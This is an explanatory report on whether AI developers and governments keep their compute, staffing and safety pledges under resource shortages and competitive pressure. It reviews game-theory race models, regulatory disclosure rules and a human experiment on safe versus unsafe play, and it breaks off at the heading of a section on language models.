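# Do AI commitments hold? Compute, staffing and safety pledges under shortages and competition

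## What was promised, and what counts as keeping it

An AI commitment, or pledge, is a public statement by a company or a state that it will do or refrain from something in developing artificial intelligence. Most of the best-known pledges come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta whose models are among the most capable yet. The practice spread after July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts sixteen signatories by July 2024. Developers have since added detailed safety policies and very large construction plans, and governments have also made pledges.

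Other people plan around these statements. Investors and power companies act on construction plans, and regulators read a developer's safety policy to learn what it has committed to do. Resource shocks and competitive pressure could both undo such plans. A resource shock is a sudden shortage or cost increase in the power, chips, memory, equipment, credit or skilled staff that a plan needs. Competitive pressure is the loss of revenue, investment, staff or strategic position that a developer or state expects if rivals move faster. The two often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one led to a broken promise.

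### Compute, safety resources and conduct

Some pledges concern compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which developers measure in chips, operations or electrical power. OpenAI's Stargate venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX planned to invest $500 billion over four years and set a target of 10 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) by 2029, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). In January 2025, the British government pledged to expand its public AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030.

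Other pledges committed staff, money or chips to safety work. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling highly capable AI. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute the same year to test frontier models before release. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that ministers created the institute without legislation. They could therefore reshape it without legislation too.

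In a pledge about safety conduct, a developer or government states what it will do, or refuse to do, when a model looks dangerous. Anthropic's former promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind is the most discussed example from a developer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

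### How promises differ in form

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces a pledge that sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments, which contains most of the forms a promise can take. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, by the next summit in France. An outsider can quickly check whether a company met that deadline. The companies also accepted an open-ended prohibition on developing or deploying any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds that they would define with outside input. On staff and money, they promised only "sufficient resources" and gave no figure, so it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a company's resources were insufficient. The companies' approaches may also "evolve in the future", provided that they explain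 the changes in public.

A unilateral commitment binds its maker whatever rivals do, while a conditional commitment applies only if a stated condition holds. Many safety frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which require a developer to respond in a defined way when a model reaches a defined level of capability. A competitor clause instead changes the developer's duty according to what rivals have done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates measures that the company expects to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to adopt alone. It also includes commitments that apply if competitors take similar steps. Under a competitor clause, a rival's new model can change what the developer is obliged to do, even though it leaves any capability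 threshold unchanged, so the developer can respond to a race without breaking its word.

Who has the power to revise or enforce a promise matters at least as much as its wording. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of promises between states, calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it, and distinguishes costly signals from steps that make a breach difficult or impossible. Promises are usually supported by contracts and reputation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) summarises the weaknesses of both from the game-theory literature: contracts leave cases out and cost money to enforce, and reputation disciplines only patient players whom others can monitor accurately. Compute plans become somewhat firmer once a developer has signed contracts for power and paid for equipment, but safety pledges rarely have an equivalent.

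California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice must send updates to the EU's AI Office. But Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that neither regime requires the developer's account to identify each changed commitment. A developer can therefore weaken a pledge and still comply with the publication rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, according to Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

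### Six outcomes

"Broken" covers too many different events to be of much use. A promise can end in any of these ways:

- Kept: the maker did what the words required, by the deadline if there was one.
- Late: the maker delivered in full after the deadline, or has moved the deadline back.
- Cut: the maker delivered less than the promised amount.
- Diverted: the money, staff or chips existed, but the maker put them to another use.
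- Rewritten before it binds: the maker changed the terms before the date or event that would have tested them.
- Abandoned: the maker dropped the promise, openly or by letting the work stop.

One promise can meet several of these outcomes. The $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya is already late and may yet be cut, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). Rewritten pledges need the most careful reading, because a new text can strengthen a pledge as well as weaken it. Zhu traces each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and codes it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document, or added. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. About three quarters of the changes traced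 this way weaken or remove a commitment.

Many promises have no outcome yet. MEED reports that 526 of 583 data-centre projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction by mid-2026. A data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so most of these promises are better described as pending than broken.

### One set of facts, several verdicts

A hypothetical developer runs 100 megawatts (MW) of compute in January 2027 and promises to "dedicate 10% of our compute to safety by the end of 2028". At that point, its safety researchers already use 9 MW. Two years later, the company runs 300 MW and attributes 18 MW to its safety department. Half of that powers the researchers' experiments, and the other half runs filters that screen customers' requests.

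| Reading of the promise | Required | Delivered | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10% of compute in January 2027, filters included | 10 MW | 18 MW | Kept |
| 10% of compute in January 2027, research only | 10 MW | 9 MW | Cut, narrowly |
| 10% of compute at the deadline, filters included | 30 MW | 18 MW | Cut by two fifths |
| 10% of compute at the deadline, research only | 30 MW | 9 MW | Cut by seven tenths |

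The company could truthfully announce that it had provided nearly twice what it had promised, and a critic could truthfully reply that research received no additional power and that its share of the company's compute fell from 9% to 3%. If the company had reserved 30 MW and then lent 12 MW of it to a product launch, "diverted" would be the better word, though "dedicate" might still look accurate in the accounts.

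A footnote in Anthropic's older policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that this made all of its commitments "conditional in principle", although many readers had taken the policy as binding.

It is probably fairest to judge a promise by what its words would ordinarily have meant when it was made, to state the baseline, and to give more than one verdict where the wording allows it. Wang and colleagues do something close to this. They found that the White House pledges lacked criteria for deciding whether a company had complied, so they divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Some indicators, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, still require a lot of judgment from the scorer. A "yes" also doesn't show whether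 the company would have done the same without the pledge.

### Why a race may push compute and safety pledges apart

Competition rewards a developer for announcing more capacity. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that recent gigawatt-scale plans are a sign that access to compute has become the main competitive constraint, and MEED adds that developers used large announcements to help raise capital. Ordinary investment theory would advise a firm to wait for more information before making an expensive, irreversible and uncertain investment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race reduces the value of waiting, because the firm that waits may come second.

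The same fear works against safety work, since testing takes time that a rival may use to move ahead. It also takes chips. Gan's model divides a developer's compute between customer services, research on more capable models, and safety research:

*i + x + s = 1*

Here *i*, *x* and *s* are the three shares. In the model's baseline, capability research takes 50% and safety 5%, which leaves 45% for customers. An extra percentage point for safety has to come from capability research or customers, and both bring in money or speed. Rost makes the same argument about budgets, that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety.

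Growth reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so if a developer kept safety at 5% of its compute, its safety compute would double too. Growth therefore makes a promise of a fixed number of chips easier to keep, but leaves a promise of a fixed share as hard to keep as before.

Competition may not always affect safety and compute pledges differently. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks the old version produced stronger defences against misuse than the company would otherwise have built. With compute, competition rewards companies as soon as they announce a data centre, but rewards them for finishing it only years later. A race may therefore produce plans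 larger than the supply of power and chips can support. If such a plan fails, the immediate cause is a shortage, but competition also contributed by encouraging the company to promise so much.

### What would show that competition was the cause

Competition caused a change if the developer, with the same supplies, evidence about risk and leaders, would have kept its promise had it not expected to lose ground to rivals. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, but different causes should leave different evidence.

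| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | The change follows a rival's advance, spares whatever costs no speed, and internal records discuss rivals | Developers without close rivals make the same change at the same time |
| Resource shock | Prices rise or deliveries slip first, and the promise revives when supply recovers | Supplies were adequate, or the maker expanded other uses of the same resource |
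| New evidence about risk | Test results come first and bear on the clause that changed | The maker cites no new findings, and only expensive clauses change |
| Change of leadership | The change follows an appointment or election, and related policies shift too | The people who made the promise also dropped it |
| Promise never realistic | The maker had no budget, site or staffing plan, and similar projects took far longer | Work ran on schedule until an identifiable event stopped it |

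Shortage and competition are the hardest pair of causes to separate. A chip shortage explains why some team in a company must go without, but not why the safety team does while the product team expands. Competition is a plausible explanation for that choice. Some shortages are also foreseeable rather than sudden. MEED lists slow permits and an ageing construction workforce among the obstacles to data centres, and planners could have known about both. A schedule that ignored them looks more like a promise that was never realistic than one broken by a shock.

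Stated motives need checking against other evidence. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors "blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. Karnofsky gave design flaws as the main reason. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had threatened the company's contract that same week, but with no clear link to the change.

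### What each kind of evidence can add

Formal models can show that competition is sufficient to produce a result under stated assumptions, but not that it did so in a particular company. Gan starts from fast racing and works out what could explain it, setting the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose a 50% research share. Gan also holds safety effort fixed in the main game, so that game cannot test whether rivalry cuts the safety share.

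Experiments can vary one pressure and hold the rest constant, which is impossible with records of real companies. Much of what an experiment can show depends on which pressure it varies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) changed the maximum private risk between its three treatments and kept a rival present in all of them. Its results can suggest how players behave when they fall behind, though that finding came from exploratory analysis. The experiment did not compare these players with others who faced no race.

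Audits and comparisons of policy texts show what a company disclosed or changed, and when, but they reveal little about what happens inside it. A zero from Wang and colleagues may mean only that they found no public proof of compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a revised document may not reflect any change in internal practice. Insider accounts can help explain why a company acted, especially if they date from before the decision became controversial, but departing staff and executives both have reasons to favor their own side. Records of pauses show developers accepting a loss while rivals continued, which is evidence against the simple claim that competition always overrides commitments.

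For compute, construction data show how often plans generally become buildings, which gives a baseline for judging any one failure. Histories of single projects can show whether the power connection, the loan or the customer fell through first. State budgets and laws extend the comparison to governments, which face elections and spending limits as well as foreign rivals. Rost's review of six governance arrangements shows the limits of such comparisons. The mandate of Britain's institute changed twice in fifteen months, which Rost attributes to political decisions, but Rost uses the six cases to suggest hypotheses and makes no causal claim from them.

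## What formal models predict about safety pledges in a race

In game theory, a safety pledge needs no enforcement if no developer would gain by breaking it while the others kept it. This situation is called a Nash equilibrium. Any other pledge needs a penalty or some other outside support to last. Models of AI races show that safe development is a Nash equilibrium under some conditions but often fails to be one.

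### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *q*, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *q* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

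Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *q*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *eq* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

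*eq*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *q* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this value exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Precautions weaken as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows, and strengthen as *µ* grows, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When *µ* is close to zero, nobody takes any precautions.

Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is, so the weak teams gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its safety according to its lead over the second team, and a close rival forces it to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues derive a formula for each case, which gives these probabilities of disaster:

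| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill *µ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then make the race safer, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win. In that case, at *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

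The effects of a safety pledge can be calculated from the model, although it doesn't include pledges. In the second row, with no information, every team settles at *q* = 0.4. If one team promised complete safety and kept its word while the other four stayed at 0.4, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 3%, while the risk of disaster would fall only from 60% to 58%. If all five teams made and kept the promise, the risk would be zero and each would still have a 20% chance of winning.

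### A race between Safe and Unsafe players

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which players choose Safe or Unsafe in each of many rounds. A Safe player bears a cost *c* each round and needs *W* rounds to finish. An Unsafe player avoids this cost and moves *s* times as fast, finishing in *W*/*s* rounds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*, and players who finish together split it. Products sold along the way bring in a smaller benefit *b* each round. A player who always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p_r*, and one who plays Unsafe in half the rounds runs half that risk.

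When the prize is close, *B*/*W* is far larger than *b*, and the small per-round terms hardly matter. In the main simulations *B* is 10,000, *W* is 100 and *b* is 4, so the prize is worth 100 a round. That leaves these average payoffs per round:

- Two Safe players split the prize after *W* rounds and get *B*/(2*W*) each.
- Two Unsafe players split it sooner, if they avoid disaster, and get (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/(2*W*) each.
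- An Unsafe player facing a Safe one takes the whole prize and gets (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/*W*, while the Safe player gets roughly nothing.

Mutual safety is better for both players than mutual risk-taking when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2, which rearranges to:

*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*

What players actually do is a separate matter. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which members of a population tend to copy whoever is doing better. In a large population, the more likely of two strategies to take over is the one that earns more against an even mix of both. Safe play earns 1/2 against a Safe rival and 0 against an Unsafe one. Unsafe play earns (1 − *p_r*)*s* and (1 − *p_r*)*s*/2, which add up to 3(1 − *p_r*)*s*/2. Safe play therefore prevails when:

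*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The two thresholds separate three regions:

| Region | Disaster probability | At *s* = 1.5 | Better for the players together | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | Below 1 − 1/*s* | Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma zone | Between the thresholds | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance zone | Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Take *s* = 1.5 and *p_r* = 0.5, in the dilemma zone. A lone Unsafe player gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 in units of *B*/*W*, and two Unsafe players get half of that each. The payoffs to one player are:

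| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Player is Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Player is Unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Both players prefer the 0.5 each gets when both are Safe to the 0.375 each gets when both are Unsafe. But each does better by being Unsafe whatever the other does, getting 0.75 instead of 0.5 if the other is Safe and 0.375 instead of 0 if the other is Unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be Safe doesn't change the payoffs.

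At *p_r* = 0.7 the game is still in the dilemma zone, but neither player gains by betraying a partner who plays Safe, because a lone Unsafe player now gets only 0.45, less than the 0.5 from mutual safety. Unsafe play still spreads because a Safe player who misjudges its rival gets nothing. The gain from betrayal disappears once *p_r* passes 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 here. A promise that both players believe could be enough above that threshold, but below it they also need a penalty.

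Han and colleagues also include a conditional player, the simplest form of a conditional commitment, who starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. This doesn't help in a close race, because playing Safe for one round against an Unsafe rival loses the prize, so the threshold stays at 1 − 1/(3*s*). Conditional safety does much better when the prize is distant and the players depend on the per-round benefits. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no monitoring, conditional players hold out against Unsafe ones once *p_r* passes 0.25, while unconditionally Safe players need about 0.64. If these models are roughly right, a promise to match rivals' safeguards becomes less effective as the race nears its end.

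Extra competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five teams, the upper threshold at *s* = 1.5 rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower threshold stays the same. The zone widens because one Unsafe team is enough to beat all the Safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe team.

The innovation zone depends on how Han and colleagues measure payoffs. They count payoffs per round, so winning the same prize in two thirds of the time counts as a gain. If players raced once and cared only about the total, two Unsafe players would split the same *B* with some chance of losing it, so they could never do better than two Safe players. "Social welfare" here is the players' average payoff and excludes harm to anyone outside the race, so the innovation zone isn't evidence that the public benefits when a developer skips safety precautions.

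### Letting the players pledge first

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a stage before the race. The two players can agree to be Safe in every round, possibly at a small cost, and the agreement stands only if both accept it. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct in the race |
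|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise Unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always Safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always Unsafe, in breach of its pledge |
| AU-out | No | Always Unsafe, and open about it |
| PS | Yes | Same as AS-in, but punishes a partner who breaks the pledge |

The payoffs from the worked example show why anyone would pledge. Two honest pledgers get 0.5 each. An honest pledger who meets an open risk-taker (AU-out) switches to Unsafe, and both get 0.375. So against either rival, an honest pledger does at least as well as an open risk-taker would, before the cost of pledging. But a player who pledges and then defects (AU-in) gets 0.75 against a trusting AS-in partner, who gets nothing.

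Under peer punishment, a betrayed player slows the violator down but also loses some of its own speed. Han and colleagues compare two versions, in which the violator always loses 1 and the punisher loses either 0.3 or 1. At *s* = 1.5, the violator drops to a speed of 0.5 in both versions. The punisher starts at 1 and drops to 0.7 in the first version, which is still faster than the violator, but it stops completely in the second.

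With either kind of punishment, open risk-takers dominate when the probability of disaster is low. Pledgers who punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, Safe players who never pledge take over, because the danger alone keeps them careful. Punishment produces more safety in the dilemma zone when punishers lose little by imposing it. If they lose a lot, some false pledgers can remain in the population.

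The most useful result is probably the comparison with a world without pledges, where players could punish any unsafe conduct. If punishers lost little by punishing, they would suppress risk-taking even in the innovation zone, where Han and colleagues consider risk-taking beneficial. Much of the dilemma zone would remain unsafe if they lost a lot. Pledges improve both cases because the penalty applies only to players who volunteered for the rule.

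Under institutional punishment, an outside body slows the violator, and the honest player loses nothing. The PS strategy drops out, but the pattern is similar. A weaker penalty, which cuts the violator's speed by 0.5 instead of 1, restrains Unsafe play less in the dilemma zone.

Signing these pledges is voluntary, but a partner or an institution then enforces them, and everyone can see a breach after one round. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts as the means of enforcement, but published safety policies rarely have such backing. The 2021 results support agreements with sanctions but give little reason to expect much from a public statement alone.

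### Why a sincere promise may not last

A developer can make a sincere promise that is no longer worth keeping when the time comes to fulfill it. Economists call this time inconsistency. It arises when the benefits of a promise come before its burdens.

Imagine a developer that promises to pause for six months if its next model proves dangerous. The promise immediately brings it trust and new recruits worth 10 units. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to pause. A pause would cost it 30 in lost business and spare it 20 in expected harm to itself, a net loss of 10. On the day of the announcement, making the promise and keeping it is worth:

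10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8

That is better than making no promise, so the developer can make the promise sincerely. Suppose the model then turns out to be dangerous. The developer has already received the 10, and pausing now would only lose 10. It is now better off breaking the promise, even though it foresaw that this could happen.

A penalty of more than 10 for breaking the promise would fix this. The developer should want such a penalty at the start, because outsiders can do the same arithmetic and may not trust the developer without one. Competition matters because it affects how much the developer loses by pausing. If rivals were far behind and the developer lost only 15 by pausing, it would have a net gain of 5 and need no penalty.

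Outsiders can't easily tell whether a promise failed because it was time-inconsistent, meaning the company would predictably have reason to break it later, or because rivals advanced faster than anyone expected. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pause pledge, which could fit either explanation.

One remedy is to make the promise impossible to break, as the "foreclosure guarantees" in *Demonstrating Restraint* would. The drawback is that nobody could then correct a flawed promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and can make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

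Threats to punish a breach can be time-inconsistent too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a long pause between governments, in which the leader threatens to restart the race if its rival breaks the agreement. In the riskiest scenario, a race that starts on the first day of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out its threat, so the threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where an immediate race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth less and can hold for only about the first 0.1 months.

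### Shared disasters, hidden progress and unequal players

Han and colleagues' basic race model rests on strong assumptions: the players are identical, they can see each other's last move, only the violator suffers the disaster, and the prize is the same size however the players behave.

Han and colleagues tested the assumption about disaster by making the Safe player lose some or all of its payoff when an Unsafe rival fails. In a close race the thresholds didn't change, because a Safe player who has lost the prize has almost no payoff left to lose. Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where both firms earn profits throughout and a disaster would permanently end them.

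In their model, two firms can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a rate *g*, where full speed for a firm is 1. Both firms are at risk whenever the more capable one is above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single figure for the risk of racing:

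- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting mutual restraint isn't.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and racing isn't.

These results assume that firms respond only to the current state of the race. In one numerical example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would be better off if both held back, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. A public pledge might be most useful in this middle range, where each firm mainly needs a reason to expect restraint from the other.

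Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's progress until it deploys a model. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, and racing remains an equilibrium however short it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so they can respond to a breach. Their model seems closer to how real safety pledges work, since these usually cover months or years.

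Gan goes further and assumes that every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and in Gan's model the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases come late and leave out private research, so this is a limiting case.

In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and the leader pauses only if it isn't too far above the safety threshold. Promises to slow down are therefore least believable from trailing firms. This fits the finding in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that lagging players chose Unsafe more often. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* instead assumes two identical players who learn about safety at a fixed rate, and lists both assumptions among its limitations.

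The prize may also depend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition between those firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it provides. The model covers harms such as toxicity, malicious use and misinformation. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, where customers may not know whether a supplier has avoided disaster through care or luck.

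### Pledges about speed and pledges about safety work

Gan's racing model comes closest to the promises that developers now discuss. Three labs share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Slowing down gives safety research more time, so each extra month of delay reduces the total hazard, and the model asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts the month. Under a common rule for all three labs, 0.25% is enough. A racing lab demands 8.3%:

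0.25% + 0.5% + 7.5% = 8.3% (after rounding)

The first term is the ordinary loss from waiting. The second arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The third is the value of a better chance of winning the prize.

Each lab therefore gains by going faster than the pace that would suit them jointly, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt that pace "would not hold". If one lab kept such a pledge anyway, its rivals would reduce capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule binding all three labs would cut it to 6%. A lone pledge would achieve 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. That share is much larger than in the calculation based on Armstrong and colleagues, where the other teams didn't respond.

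Promises to do more safety work have a different weakness, which is that labs can use part of the extra protection to go faster. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Combined with a common rule on speed, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4.1%. The size of the effect is doubtful, because customers bring in no money in the model and labs can take compute away from them for free, which a real developer would find expensive.

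The results also depend on the size of the reward for arriving first. In Gan's model, halving that reward lowers capability research to 8% of compute and the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises research to the model's maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%. Gan assumes a starting risk of 75%, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing lab would accept a month's delay for a 1.7% reduction in hazard, which is still about seven times what the common rule requires. The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages.

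Some pledges could fail even if nobody wanted to break them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Rivals appear in the model only as the reason for the deadline. In the main scenario, without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even if all compute went to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no allocation of compute could keep both promises. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator or developer that makes both promises today can't know whether it can keep them.

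## What experiments and simulation games show

The experiments and games in this section each include a safety promise, a rival or a sudden shortage, but none combines all three.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han turned the Safe and Unsafe choices of Han and colleagues' theoretical model into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company in a technological race against one other player. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

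Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, each player also earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Only winners risked a setback, which would wipe out all their points from the race. As in the theoretical model, this risk rose in proportion to a player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

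These rules make a single Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round race, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once and the other keeps choosing Safe, the player who chose Unsafe finishes half a step ahead with 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so that player's expected score is still about 99 points.

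Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group.

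The researchers added the 10% group later. Its players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than players in either of the other groups in a direct comparison. But 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

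With their predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Their clearest finding was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002). This is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so the odds ratio is:

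*e*^0.607 ≈ 1.83

A player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would therefore have a 65% chance after seeing the rival choose it. In the same model, each step of lead over the rival reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the researchers left out each player's first-round choice, that coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113).

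| Model | Odds ratio after rival's Unsafe choice | p | Odds ratio per step ahead | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fullest model | 1.83 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Without the first-round choice | 1.90 | 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.113 |
| Mixed-effects model, the type registered in advance | 1.33 | 0.057 | 0.75 | 0.064 |

The table applies to players whose own last choice was Safe, and its figures for being ahead also assume the rival's last choice was Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the fullest model gives a small positive coefficient for being ahead (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170). A simpler model without these distinctions also gives a positive coefficient, but it is not significant. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests.

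Exploratory results like these deserve less weight because the researchers chose what to examine after seeing the data. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant variables will find, on average, one that looks significant at the 5% level, so a p-value of 0.048 in one version of a model is easy to get this way. The link with the rival's last choice is more convincing because it is positive in every version, but it may not be causal. Each choice depends on what happened earlier in the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han describe the results as associations.

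If players do copy each other's risks, conditional commitments could be fragile, because one developer's breach might lead others to break their commitments too. The experiment can't test this directly, since no player made a promise. Players also never suddenly lost money or equipment they had counted on, the stakes were tiny, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Language models in the same race

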